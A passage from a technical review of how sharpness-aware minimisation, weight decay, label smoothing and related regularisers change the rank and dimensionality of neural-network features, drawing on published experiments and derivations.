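Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) uses a first gradient to find the small weight change that raises the loss fastest. It then computes a second gradient at the changed weights and uses it to update the original weights. Each update therefore needs two backward passes.

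### Intermediate blocks of a ResNet

Andriushchenko and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and counted the principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance in the features. They used the features after the third of the network's four groups of blocks, because neural collapse in the last group obscures SAM's effect.

On all three datasets, the count fell steadily as $\rho$ increased. Test error fell at first and then rose, so the network with the fewest components wasn't the most accurate. The trend held with a bare training recipe and a well-tuned one, at variance thresholds of 95% and 99.9%, and with larger batches. It depended on data augmentation (random crops and mirror images), and adding weight decay alone didn't produce it.

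The reductions look modest for the two SAM variants whose CIFAR-10 counts the paper tabulates. With ASAM, which scales the perturbation to the size of the weights, the count fell from 5,048 to 4,699, or 7%, at the radius with the lowest test error. At the largest radius it fell to 4,383, but test error rose from 7.29% to 10.64%. With GAM, which penalises the size of the gradient, the count fell from 7,633 to 7,303, or 4%, at the best radius.

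These counts far exceed the number of channels in a ResNet layer, so every position in every feature map must count as a separate dimension. They aren't comparable to counts from a penultimate layer with one number per channel. They may also be too low, because 10,240 images allow at most 10,239 components and the GAM baseline reaches three quarters of that limit. A larger sample could change the size of the reduction.

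### Image transformers and image–text models

For ImageNet, Andriushchenko and colleagues measured publicly available models. Most were vision transformers (ViTs), which divide an image into patches and use attention to combine information across them. One was an MLP-Mixer, which uses fully connected layers instead of attention. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the 99% PCA count after standard training, then after SAM. Andriushchenko and colleagues call both large transformers ViT-L/16.

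| Model | After half the blocks | After three quarters | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 412 → 346 | 467 → 426 | 680 → 617 |
| ViT-B/32 | 390 → 362 | 484 → 440 | 672 → 654 |
| ViT-L, first | 387 → 250 | 595 → 314 | 903 → 820 |
| ViT-L, second | 469 → 318 | 595 → 442 | 898 → 844 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 425 → 369 | 301 → 477 | 695 → 620 |

The count fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons, by 3–11% in the last block and by as much as 47% earlier in the network. The exception is the Mixer after three quarters of its blocks, where SAM raised the count by 58%. The standard Mixer may be the unusual one here, since its count falls from 425 to 301 and then rises to 695, while the SAM model's count rises steadily from 369 to 477 to 620. Andriushchenko and colleagues didn't train these models, so they couldn't ensure that each pair differed only in the use of SAM, and each number comes from a single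 model. They expect a stronger effect at larger radii than the small ones used for the released models.

They also fine-tuned an image encoder and the language model BERT on captioned photographs from the MS-COCO dataset, to give each picture and its caption similar feature vectors. This task has no classes, so neural collapse does not occur and they could measure the last layer directly. SAM lowered the PCA count for both images and text. It also lowered the retrieval error, the rate at which the model matches a picture or caption to the wrong partner. OpenAI had already used this effect in its image generator DALL·E 2, where combining SAM with PCA cut the number of tokens the model had to predict by a factor of three.

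### How an update switches units off

Andriushchenko and colleagues derive why flatness in the weights should affect the features of a two-layer ReLU network $f(x)=\sum_j a_j\,\sigma(w_j^\top x)$, where $\sigma$ is the ReLU. They update on one example at a time, with error $r=f(x)-y$ and squared loss $\ell=\tfrac12r^2$.

For small $\rho$, the gradient at the perturbed weights is approximately the gradient of

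$$\ell+\rho\,\|\nabla\ell\|_2 .$$

SAM thus adds a penalty on the size of the loss gradient. Because $\nabla\ell=r\nabla f$, the penalty equals $\rho|r|\,\|\nabla f\|_2$, and for this network

$$\|\nabla f\|_2^2=\sum_j\sigma(w_j^\top x)^2+\|x\|_2^2\sum_j a_j^2\,\sigma'(w_j^\top x)^2 .$$

The first sum comes from the outgoing weights $a_j$. The derivative of $f$ with respect to $a_j$ is the output of unit $j$, so the penalty grows with the unit's activity. The second sum comes from the incoming weights. It depends on $w_j$ only through whether the unit is on or off, so its derivative with respect to $w_j$ is zero almost everywhere.

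Differentiating the penalty with respect to $w_j$ gives two terms. One points in the usual direction for fitting the label and merely enlarges that step. The other changes the unit's weighted sum, or pre-activation, by

$$-\,\eta\,\rho\,\frac{|r|\,\|x\|_2^2}{\|\nabla f\|_2}\,\sigma(w_j^\top x).$$

This is their Proposition 1, up to a constant. The change is never positive, and it is zero for units that are already off. With a learning rate of 0.1, $\rho=0.6$, an error of 2, a gradient norm of 2 and an input of length 1, the change cuts every active pre-activation by 6%.

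A proportional cut of this size can't take a pre-activation below zero on the same example, but it can on another example, because the unit uses the same weights for both. Suppose a unit has weights $(1,-0.97)$. Its pre-activation is 1 on the input $(1,0)$ and 0.03 on the input $(1,1)$. After an update on the first input, the 6% cut leaves weights of $(0.94,-0.97)$, so the pre-activation on the second input becomes −0.03 and the unit switches off there. Once a unit is off on every training example, both terms vanish and its incoming weights stop changing, so it stays off.

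The term is proportional to the error, so it acts most strongly early in training. But the fitting term retains a component proportional to $\rho\|\nabla f\|_2$ even when the error is tiny, which probably explains why large radii hinder convergence.

The derivation relies on a small $\rho$, but Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained networks with the gradient penalty alone and saw the same loss of rank and active units. A more important limitation is that the derivation covers only single examples. With a batch of 256 images, SAM penalises the size of the average gradient, in which gradients from different images can cancel, so the simple formula no longer applies as it stands.

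### One hundred units learning from three

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the mechanism in a small network. A teacher network with three ReLU units labelled 20 random three-dimensional inputs, and they trained a student network with 100 units on those labels. They used SAM for the first half of training and then turned it off so that the student could converge fully.

The feature rank, measured as the number of principal components needed to explain 99.99% of the variance, fell from 19 to 4. The threshold was raised to this level to give a smoother trend. The standard student's rank of 19 was the maximum possible, because PCA can find at most 19 components in 20 points. At the largest radius, 0.6, only 10 of the 100 units were active on any training example, and even fewer contributed to the 99.99% of the variance.

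The weight norms rose as $\rho$ increased, whereas weight decay reduces them. Theories that derive low rank from small weights therefore don't explain this result. SAM switched ReLU units off by moving their pre-activations below zero, which doesn't require shrinking their weights.

Units with a tanh or absolute-value activation also became inactive under SAM, though neither function has a flat region at zero. Without a bias term, such a unit can be inactive on all 20 inputs only if its incoming weights are close to zero. The pull on pre-activations may be similar in these networks, but the units must become inactive through a different mechanism.

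### Other routes to low rank in deep networks

In a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a ReLU at the end of each block, 77% of the units in the last block stayed active after sharpness-aware training at $\rho=0.6$, compared with 100% after standard training. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute part of the reduction in rank to this loss of active units, but they note that the two trends don't match perfectly.

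SAM hardly changed the number of dimensions at the penultimate layer. The PCA count with SAM was lower early in training but ended slightly above the standard network's ten, perhaps because a large radius leaves neural collapse a little less complete. A test of only this layer would have missed the low-rank effect.

Unit pruning explains even less of the rank reduction in the vision transformer trained on MS-COCO. Almost every attention block raised the rank of the features, but by less when $\rho$ was larger, and this accounted for most of the reduction. The ordinary layers between the attention blocks partly offset it, as they tended to add more rank as $\rho$ grew. These layers use GeLU, a smooth variant of ReLU, and the number of active GeLU units didn't fall. Rank also fell when Andriushchenko and colleagues froze the text encoder and trained a single linear layer on top, which has no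 activations to switch off.

Others have looked for a link between flatness and inactive units that doesn't depend on SAM or on a network having two layers. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness*, related the two through a chain of upper bounds for deep networks. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, replaced the bounds with an equality, in which the share of non-zero activations is a weighted measure of flatness divided by the product of the squared size of the layer's inputs and the squared gradient on its activations. In their measurements, the denominator grew faster than the numerator during training, so activations became sparser.

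This supports a connection between flatness and sparse activity, but activity can be sparse without any unit being dead. If each of 100 units responds to a different 1% of the images, 99% of the activations are zero, yet every unit is active on some images and the features can span 99 dimensions or more.

Flatness doesn't determine dimension in general either. In *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023) proved that flatness limits how much a network's output responds to tiny random changes around an image, subject to factors such as the weight norms. Flatness doesn't limit the participation ratio of the response, which depends only on the relative sizes of the response's covariance eigenvalues. Their sensitivity bound for penultimate features is informative only if there are at least as many classes as units, which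 excludes a 512-unit layer with ten classes.

### Forcing the rank down

SAM lowers feature rank and improves accuracy. To test whether the lower rank causes the improvement, Andriushchenko and colleagues imposed low rank directly on the image–text task. They replaced the last weight matrix of each encoder with a product $UV$, where $U$ has $h$ columns and $V$ has $h$ rows, so everything the layer outputs must pass through $h$ dimensions. They varied $h$ and left the rest of the training unchanged.

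| Retrieval error | Standard | Best change with bottleneck | Change with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 23.3% | −0.6 points | −4.7 points |
| Text | 22.2% | +0.7 points | −3.0 points |

The bottleneck barely improved results on images and made them slightly worse on text. Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that low rank is a useful side effect of SAM, not the source of its better generalisation on natural data. The U-shaped error curves also support this conclusion, since rank keeps falling after error starts to rise.

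The test is fairly strong evidence against the simplest causal explanation, that fewer dimensions at the last layer are enough. It leaves open whether the reductions inside the network matter, because the bottleneck constrained only the last layer. The bottleneck also fixed the number of dimensions in advance, while with SAM the number depends on the data.

### Fewer dimensions, better features

Later experiments have also found the low-rank effect, though its size varies. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon*, Zhong, Milsom and Murray (2026) trained small vision transformers on CIFAR-100 over a range of radii. Large radii lowered the effective rank of the features, weights and gradients. Replacing the usual optimiser, AdamW, with Muon kept these ranks higher across the whole range. Muon sets the non-zero singular values of each weight update to roughly 1, so the update moves the weights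 about equally far in every direction it contains instead of mostly along a few dominant ones.

This comparison also provides evidence on whether low rank helps. On ImageNet, ordinary SAM raised the accuracy of a vision transformer by about 4.9 percentage points with AdamW and 5.0 with Muon. If the gain came from low rank, we would expect it to be smaller with Muon, which preserves rank. The evidence is indirect, because Zhong and colleagues measured rank in a smaller network on a different dataset. They tentatively suggest that Muon's higher rank helps it to withstand perturbations without losing capacity, which would make low rank a disadvantage.

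Chang and Khanna (2025), in *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD*, offer a theory of why SAM should lead to solutions with fewer features. They study which solutions an optimiser stays near once it reaches them. A solution is more stable when many training examples share the same directions of curvature, a property they call coherence. Solutions built from a few shared features are more coherent. SAM makes the stability condition stricter, so it should move away from solutions with many separate features, even when they are as flat as solutions with a few shared ones.

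Chang and Khanna's measurements give the theory only mild support. In a two-layer ReLU network, the number of components needed to explain 90% of the variance was 6.2 both with ordinary training and with SAM at $\rho=0.01$, 6.0 at $\rho=0.05$ and 5.6 at $\rho=0.1$. The largest drop is about half a component, reported without error bars. Coherence roughly halved under SAM, although according to the theory SAM favours coherent solutions. Chang and Khanna argue that a flatter solution needs less coherence to be stable.

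Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They used datasets in which two features both predict the label and ordinary training learns one of them better. After training, they fitted a new linear classifier for each feature to the last-layer representations, using data in which the two features were uncorrelated. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, SAM reduced the error from 10.9% to 8.7% for hair colour, the easier feature, and from 20.9% to 15.1% for gender, the harder one. The average error for the harder feature also fell on the other three datasets, though on Waterbirds the drop from 21.8% to 19.7% was about as large as the variation between runs.

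They attribute this to the perturbation, which moves the weights in a direction that increases the loss and so weakens the feature the classifier relies on most. At the perturbed weights the harder feature counts for relatively more, so the next gradient emphasises examples that the harder feature misclassifies, and the update takes a larger step towards learning that feature.

A network's features can improve while its PCA count falls, because a feature needs only one direction to be readable. Suppose hair colour has variance 9, gender has variance 0.5, and fifty noise directions have variance 0.01 each. Reaching 99% of the variance takes 42 components. If SAM changed these variances to 6, 3.5 and 0.001, the count would drop to 2 even though gender had become much easier to read. The participation ratio would rise from 1.2 to 1.9. Springer and colleagues didn't measure rank, so it is unknown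 whether their networks changed this way.

The stage of training may also explain part of the disagreement. In *Minor First, Major Last*, Moon, Si and Yun (2026) analysed a two-layer linear network in which each input coordinate has its own pair of weights. Ordinary gradient descent comes to rely on the largest coordinate. SAM reaches the same solution in the limit if its loss goes to zero, but before that it can rely on smaller coordinates.

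The reason is the fixed length of SAM's perturbation. Consider a single training example whose coordinates have sizes $\mu_j$, with equal weights in each pair. Apart from a common factor, each pair of weights grows at the relative rate

$$\mu_j\Big(1-\frac{\rho\,\mu_j}{N}\Big),$$

where $N$ measures the size of the gradient and increases as the weights grow. Take coordinates of size 1 and 2 with $\rho=1$. At $N=2.5$ the rates are 0.6 and 0.4, so the smaller coordinate grows faster. At $N=4$ they are 0.75 and 1.0, and the larger one takes over. Real networks are far more complicated, but the example shows that the features SAM favours can change during training, so a comparison made after 20 epochs needn't agree with one made after 200.

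## Weight decay, label smoothing and other common regularisers

SAM lowers feature rank while the weights grow. Weight decay also lowers rank, at least in the weight matrices, but it shrinks the weights. Most people who train image classifiers use weight decay and many add label smoothing, so these methods also shape the "standard" networks that researchers compare with adversarially trained ones. The evidence points to several effects, in different layers, that can produce similar dimension counts, rather than to adversarial training and the other methods all removing the same dimensions.

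### Why weight decay favours low-rank weights

Weight decay adds $\lambda\|W\|_F^2$ to the loss for each weight matrix $W$, which is $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared singular values of $W$. On its own, this penalty doesn't favour low rank. In a single matrix, two singular values of 1 give a penalty of $2\lambda$, while one singular value of 2 gives $4\lambda$, so the penalty is lower when the same total is spread over more directions.

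In a single linear layer, weight decay favours spreading strength across many directions, but adding layers reverses this effect. Suppose a signal passes through $L$ linear layers, each of which scales one direction by $s^{1/L}$. The direction ends up with strength $s$, and the penalty is $L\,s^{2/L}$. With two layers, the penalty is the same for one direction of strength 2 as for two of strength 1. With four layers, it is 5.7 for the single strong direction and 8 for the two weaker ones. A deep network can therefore keep its weights small by concentrating its strength in a few directions.

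Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022), in *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, proved a version of this for ReLU networks. Suppose a network with $k$ layers fits the training data and no weight matrix in it has a Frobenius norm above $B$. Among deeper networks with $k'$ layers that also fit the data exactly, take the one with the smallest weights. For its $i$-th matrix, let $r_i$ be the largest singular value divided by the Frobenius norm. The average of these ratios satisfies

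$$\frac{r_1+r_2+\dots+r_{k'}}{k'}\ \ge\ B^{-k/k'}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that the matrix has rank 1, and the stable rank is one over the square of the ratio. A deep network can spread the necessary scaling over many layers, so each Frobenius norm can be close to 1. But to turn an input of length at most 1 into an output of at least 1, the layers' largest singular values must average at least 1, so the other singular values must be small. With $k=3$ and $B=10$, the bound allows a typical stable rank of about 10 in a six-layer network but only 1.6 in a thirty-layer one.

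The theorem covers fully connected networks with a single output, whereas a ten-class classifier has ten. It also assumes that training finds the smallest weights that fit the data, which weight decay encourages but doesn't guarantee.

Without weight decay or depth, the preference for low rank can disappear. Timor and colleagues trained tiny two-layer ReLU networks on two examples with no regularisation. A first-layer matrix of rank 1 could have fitted the data perfectly. Of 288 runs, 79 reached a negligible loss, and all 79 ended with a rank-2 matrix that was not close to rank 1.

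Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, give a different argument, which makes no assumptions about the data and doesn't need training to find a minimum. With learning rate $\mu$, each step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the weights to

$$W_{t+1}=(1-2\mu\lambda)\,W_t-\mu\,G_t,$$

where $G_t$ is the average gradient over a batch of $B$ images. In a fully connected layer, the gradient from one image is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank at most 1, and $G_t$ has rank at most $B$. After $n$ steps, the old weights have shrunk by a factor of $(1-2\mu\lambda)^n$, and everything added since has rank at most $nB$. The network gradually forgets its old weights, and what remains is a sum of recent low-rank updates. Once the size of the weights settles, the matrix, scaled to norm 1, lies within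 $\epsilon$ of one whose rank is at most

$$\frac{B\,\log(2/\epsilon)}{2\mu\lambda}.$$

For a convolutional layer, the bound is multiplied by the number of image patches to which the layer applies its weights.

The formula implies that smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay should lower the rank. Galanti and colleagues measured rank by counting the singular values above a thousandth of the largest. They found all three trends in ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, and similar behaviour in VGG-16 and a small vision transformer. Without weight decay, batch size hardly affected the rank.

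The bound is far too loose to explain the measured ranks. With ordinary settings ($B=128$, $\mu=0.1$, $\lambda=0.0005$) and $\epsilon=0.1$, it allows a rank of 3.8 million in a layer that may have 512 units. Galanti and colleagues also trained a network with layers of 10,000 units on batches of six images to show that the bound can be informative. Even there, with an error of 30% of the matrix's norm ($\epsilon=0.3$), it allows a rank of about 7,100. Successive gradients must overlap far more than the argument requires, for reasons it doesn't explain.

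When Galanti and colleagues varied only the batch size, networks with lower-rank weights had slightly better test accuracy. This is weak evidence that low rank helps, because smaller batches also make the gradients noisier. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise found that stronger weight decay lowers the rank of weight matrices, and that too much makes their norms collapse. Moderate weight decay could improve performance, but networks with very strong decay still generalised despite their much lower rank.

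### From weights to features

The effect of weight decay on feature dimensionality has to be measured on the features themselves, because a low-rank weight matrix doesn't guarantee low-dimensional features. If the matrix feeding a layer has rank 1, every unit's weighted sum is a multiple of one quantity $s$. The units can still have different biases and produce outputs such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-3)$. None of these is a weighted combination of the others, so 512 units could span 512 dimensions, although most of the variance would lie in a few. Skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, can also restore dimensions that a low-rank matrix removes. Conversely, a full-rank matrix produces low-dimensional weighted sums if its inputs are low-dimensional.

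*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) examines vision transformers with twelve layers and 384-dimensional embeddings, trained on CIFAR-10 with increasing weight decay.

| Weight decay | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA count at 95% | 29 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Attack correlation | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

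These weight decay values are much larger than the 0.0005 common with SGD, but AdamW multiplies them by a learning rate of at most 0.001. At that maximum rate, weight decay shrinks the weights by 0.01% per step at the weakest setting and 0.2% at the strongest.

The fall from 29 components to 9 may just reflect tighter clustering within each class, since full neural collapse with ten classes gives 9 components. The counts of 8 and 6 are too low for a perfect simplex, so the strongest weight decay must have pushed the features away from that shape, leaving little variance in some directions that could separate classes.

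Stevinson and colleagues expected this to matter because overlapping class directions interfere with one another, and attacks can exploit this interference. The attack correlation in the table tests one prediction of this theory. Let $w_c$ be the row of the final classifier for class $c$. When an attack changes the predicted class of an image from $s$ to $t$, moving the features along $w_t-w_s$ changes the logit of another class $c$ in proportion to $w_c^\top(w_t-w_s)$. For every class except $s$ and $t$, whose logits the attack changes by design, they compared this predicted side effect with the actual effect of the pixel perturbation on the logit, estimated from gradients. The correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79 as weight decay increased.

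They conclude that standard regularisation may inadvertently make networks more vulnerable. The weight-decay experiment doesn't test this directly, because they report neither clean accuracy nor accuracy under attack for these networks. The correlation measures how well the classifier's geometry predicts an attack's side effects, not how easily the attack succeeds. It also ignores the size of those side effects, so even a small departure from a perfect simplex, where every predicted side effect is zero, could produce a high correlation.

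They do report accuracy for other CIFAR-10 transformers, in which they reduced the dimension by inserting a narrow layer before the classifier. In the table below, "overlap" is the average absolute cosine between two rows of the classifier. The accuracies under attack come from a separate evaluation, in which clean accuracy was nearly the same.

| Width of the narrow layer | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
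| Clean accuracy | 58.7% | 79.0% | 87.4% | 89.3% |
| Overlap | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Attack correlation | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy under PGD, limit 2/255 | 11.5% | 12.9% | 13.4% | 13.8% |

An overlap of 0.12 is almost equal to the 0.11 of a perfect simplex, while 0.61 is the overlap of ten directions spaced evenly around a circle. Moving from the first arrangement to the second lowered clean accuracy by 31 points but accuracy under attack by only 2.3 points. Under attack, the network with the narrowest layer still correctly classified about 20% of the images it had got right before, compared with 15% for the widest.

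Stevinson and colleagues take the flat accuracy under attack as evidence that vulnerability isn't just a lack of capacity. But the flat accuracy gives little support to the idea that more overlap makes an image classifier more vulnerable. All these networks were already so easy to fool that accuracy had little room to fall, so attacks with smaller perturbations would be a better test. The experiment is good evidence that weight decay lowers the PCA count, but weak evidence that this harms robustness. Their standard training recipe also includes label smoothing and dropout, so weight decay probably wasn't the only factor.

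### Tight clusters at equal distances

Label smoothing affects the features through the wrong-class logits. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, explain this by treating each row $w_k$ of the final classifier as a template for class $k$. The squared distance from a feature vector $h$ to the template is

$$\|h-w_k\|^2=h^\top h-2h^\top w_k+w_k^\top w_k .$$

The first term is the same for every class and the last is usually similar across classes, so a larger logit $h^\top w_k$ means a smaller distance. Smoothed targets give every wrong class the same probability. To match them, the network must place each feature vector close to the correct template and equally far from all the others. With one-hot targets, the loss falls as the correct logit rises further above the others, but it does not directly push the wrong logits to be equal.

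To see the effect, Müller and colleagues projected the penultimate features of three classes at a time onto the plane through the three templates. The classes formed broad clusters without label smoothing, whereas smoothing made the clusters of training images much tighter and placed them at the corners of a regular triangle. This happened on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with three architectures. It didn't depend on better accuracy, as the CIFAR-10 networks scored 86.8% without smoothing and 86.7% with it.

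The tightening removes information. On ImageNet, they plotted toy poodles and miniature poodles with tench, a fish. Without smoothing, the features varied continuously between the poodles and the tench, so it was possible to measure how much each poodle resembled a tench. Smoothing nearly erased this variation.

This loss of information hurts distillation, where a smaller student network learns from a larger teacher's output probabilities. On MNIST, a teacher trained with dropout had an error of 0.67% and produced a student with an error of 0.74%. A teacher trained with label smoothing instead had a lower error, 0.59%, but its student had a higher one, 0.91%. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) reproduced the tight clusters but pointed out that smoothing also moves similar classes further apart, which makes them easier to distinguish. *Label Smoothing++*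 (2025) treats the equal distances as a defect and changes the targets so that related classes can stay closer together.

A projection onto a plane can't show how many dimensions the features occupy. In *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024) instead used the measures of neural collapse. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 (another ten-class image set) for 800 epochs, with the same weight decay and no data augmentation. With label smoothing at 0.05, the features of each class clustered more tightly and the class means came closer to a simplex, and both happened faster. Even at the same level of within-class tightness, the class means were closer to a simplex with smoothing, which is consistent with its pressure towards equal logits for the wrong classes. Guo and colleagues also found that, in the simplified model where training sets the features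 directly, smoothing makes the loss surface around the solution better conditioned. Its curvature differs less between directions, so gradient descent should reach the solution faster.

More complete collapse can move two measures of dimension in opposite directions. Suppose a ten-class network has 8% of its variance within classes, spread evenly over 512 directions, and similar classes lie close together, so the nine directions between class means have unequal variances of 35, 20, 12, 8, 6, 4, 3, 2 and 2% of the total. If label smoothing then reduces the within-class share to 1% and makes the nine variances equal, the 95% PCA count falls from 192 to 9 because most of the within-class variance has gone. The participation ratio rises from 5.2 to 9.2 because the variance between class means is now evenly spread. Both measures would reflect real changes in the features, and neither change involves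 switching off a unit.

Label smoothing does change how units respond. *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) found that it made activity in the penultimate layer sparser on MNIST, and that training on random wrong labels made it sparser still. Most units became associated with a particular digit. These units don't activate on most images but aren't dead, so they differ from the roughly 400 inactive units that Shafahi and colleagues found on MNIST after combining label smoothing with Gaussian noise.

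### Nine losses on ImageNet

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, made the broadest comparison of these methods. They trained eight ResNet-50s on ImageNet with each of nine losses or regularisers. Apart from ordinary cross-entropy, label smoothing and dropout (which randomly zeroes penultimate units during training), these were:

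- a penalty on the squared size of the logits, much like logit squeezing but without added noise;
- extra weight decay on the final layer;
- logit normalisation, which fixes the length of the logit vector;
- cosine softmax, which computes logits from the angles between features and class weights;
- sigmoid cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question;
- squared error.

They measured class separation as

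$$R^2=1-\frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}},$$

where $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average cosine distance between images of the same class and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ the average over all pairs. If every feature vector is scaled to length 1, $R^2$ is the share of the variance that lies between classes. To test whether the features are useful for other tasks, they froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its penultimate features for eight other datasets, two of which appear below.

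| Loss or regulariser | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | CIFAR-100, frozen features | Car models, frozen features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.349 | 76.9% | 60.3% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 75.2% | 54.8% |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9% | 0.427 | 75.7% | 56.1% |
| Dropout | 77.5% | 0.461 | 75.0% | 54.7% |
| Logit normalisation | 77.8% | 0.517 | 72.9% | 45.4% |
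| Extra final-layer decay | 77.7% | 0.572 | 73.7% | 50.3% |
| Logit penalty | 77.7% | 0.601 | 72.3% | 48.3% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 71.3% | 36.7% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 56.3% | 15.3% |

Every alternative loss separated the classes more than cross-entropy did, and more separation generally went with worse transfer, with a rank correlation of −0.93 between separation and transfer performance. The losses differ in other ways too, so Kornblith and colleagues also varied a single setting, the temperature of cosine softmax, which controls how sharply it favours the best-matching class. Raising it from 0.04 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at about 77.6%, but class separation rose from 0.562 to 0.770 and accuracy on car models fell from 45.1% to 25.7%. This makes it much more likely that the new task needed the within-class variation that was lost. That variation could include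 details such as headlight shape, which help to distinguish car models but not to recognise a broad ImageNet class.

The frozen features did better when the new task shared classes with ImageNet. On a set of 37 cat and dog breeds, 25 of which are ImageNet classes, somewhat greater separation between classes improved transfer. When Kornblith and colleagues retrained all the layers on the new task instead of freezing them, average accuracy ranged only from 85.1% to 86.4% across the nine losses.

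All eight alternatives reduce the within-class share of the variance, so they might all produce the same kind of collapse. Combining them gave no further gain in ImageNet accuracy, which supports this. By contrast, stronger data augmentation raised accuracy with cross-entropy from 77.0% to 77.7% but barely changed class separation.

The resulting features still differ in how many units are active. On average, 92.8% of penultimate-layer activations were non-zero after cross-entropy training, compared with less than 25% after training with logit normalisation, cosine softmax or squared error. The logit penalty did not bring the figure below 25%, though it separated the classes more than logit normalisation did. So two methods that both restrict the logits can reduce within-class variance with quite different patterns of unit activity.

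Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to compare 18 networks, two for each loss, and found similar representations in roughly the first two thirds of the blocks, whatever the loss. In the last few layers, two cross-entropy networks with different random starting weights were more similar to each other than to networks trained with other losses, so the differences between losses there are larger than chance variation between runs. CKA doesn't identify which directions a loss removed, and the comparison included no adversarially trained network, so these results don't show whether label smoothing and adversarial training remove the same directions.

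These results also don't show that the effective dimension fell on ImageNet. With 1,000 classes, the features can still vary along 999 dimensions after all within-class variance is removed. The alternative losses also made the angles between class means more equal, which tends to spread the variance between classes over more directions. The standard deviation of the cosines between class means was 0.119 for cross-entropy, 0.096 for label smoothing and 0.057 for the logit penalty. A regulariser might therefore change the features in the same way on both datasets, but lower the PCA count on CIFAR-10 and raise it on ImageNet. The change may also not be visible in the overall feature spectrum. Kornblith and colleagues found that this spectrum didn't distinguish sigmoid cross-entropy from ordinary cross-entropy, whereas the spectrum of the class means clearly did.

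Cross-entropy networks on ImageNet were also far from the collapsed state common on CIFAR-10. About 65% of the variance of their scaled features lay within classes. Class separation peaked at epoch 32 and then fell, whereas in neural collapse it keeps rising. Regularisers thus had much more within-class variance to remove than they would in a collapsed CIFAR-10 network.

Extra weight decay on the final layer raised class separation from 0.349 to 0.572. This is plausibly because, with smaller classifier weights, the class means must differ more to produce the same logit gap, so the earlier layers must separate the classes more. Here a penalty on one weight matrix changes the features without requiring the network to use fewer dimensions.

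### Class selectivity and the early layers

Label smoothing and its alternatives mostly change the last layers. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, used a regulariser that acts on every convolutional layer, and found its clearest effect on dimension near the input. A unit's selectivity index is

$$\mathrm{SI}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}},$$

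where $\mu_{\max}$ is its mean activation for the class that activates it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ its mean activation for the other classes. A unit that averages 5 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.67. The regulariser subtracts $\alpha$ times the average index from the loss, so a positive $\alpha$ encourages units to specialise in one class and a negative $\alpha$ discourages it.

The experiments used ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class dataset, and the smaller ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. Each setting had 20 runs for ResNet-18 and ResNet-20, and five for ResNet-50. More selective networks needed fewer principal components to explain 95% of the variance. This held throughout ResNet-20 but only up to about the ninth layer of ResNet-18. Thresholds of 90% and 99% gave similar results, as did a method that estimates the dimension of curved surfaces from distances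 between neighbouring points.

Selectivity doesn't have to lower dimension, because the same ten class means can occupy the same nine dimensions whether each unit responds to one class or several. The link between the two is therefore an experimental finding about these networks, not a consequence of the definition.

Selective networks were also more robust to adversarial attacks but less robust to ordinary corruptions such as blur and noise. Discouraging selectivity raised ResNet-18's accuracy on corrupted images from 13.5% to 17%, but also made attacks more effective. Leavitt and Morcos applied PCA to the difference between clean and perturbed activations. In early layers, attacks changed the activations along more dimensions than corruptions did, and along more dimensions in the less selective networks. They suggest that a network is easier to attack when many of its units respond consistently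 to small changes in the image.

Early-layer dimension and vulnerability rose together, but dimension may not be the cause. Selective networks also had smaller gradients of the output with respect to the pixels, which would make them harder to attack at any dimension. The attack was also weak. Its nominal limit was 16/255, but its step size was 0.0001, so the 40-step version used for the dimension measurements could move a pixel by only 0.004, or about 1/255. However, when attacks were transferred from unregularised networks to check for gradient masking, the selective networks withstood the stronger ones better.

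Leavitt and Morcos associate low dimension with robustness, while Stevinson and colleagues associate it with vulnerability, but the two groups measured different parts of the network. Low dimension in an early layer may mean that fewer image details get through for an attacker to manipulate, whereas just before the classifier it may mean that the classes have too little room to stay apart. Neither group varied the dimension of one layer while holding the others fixed, so both interpretations remain possible.

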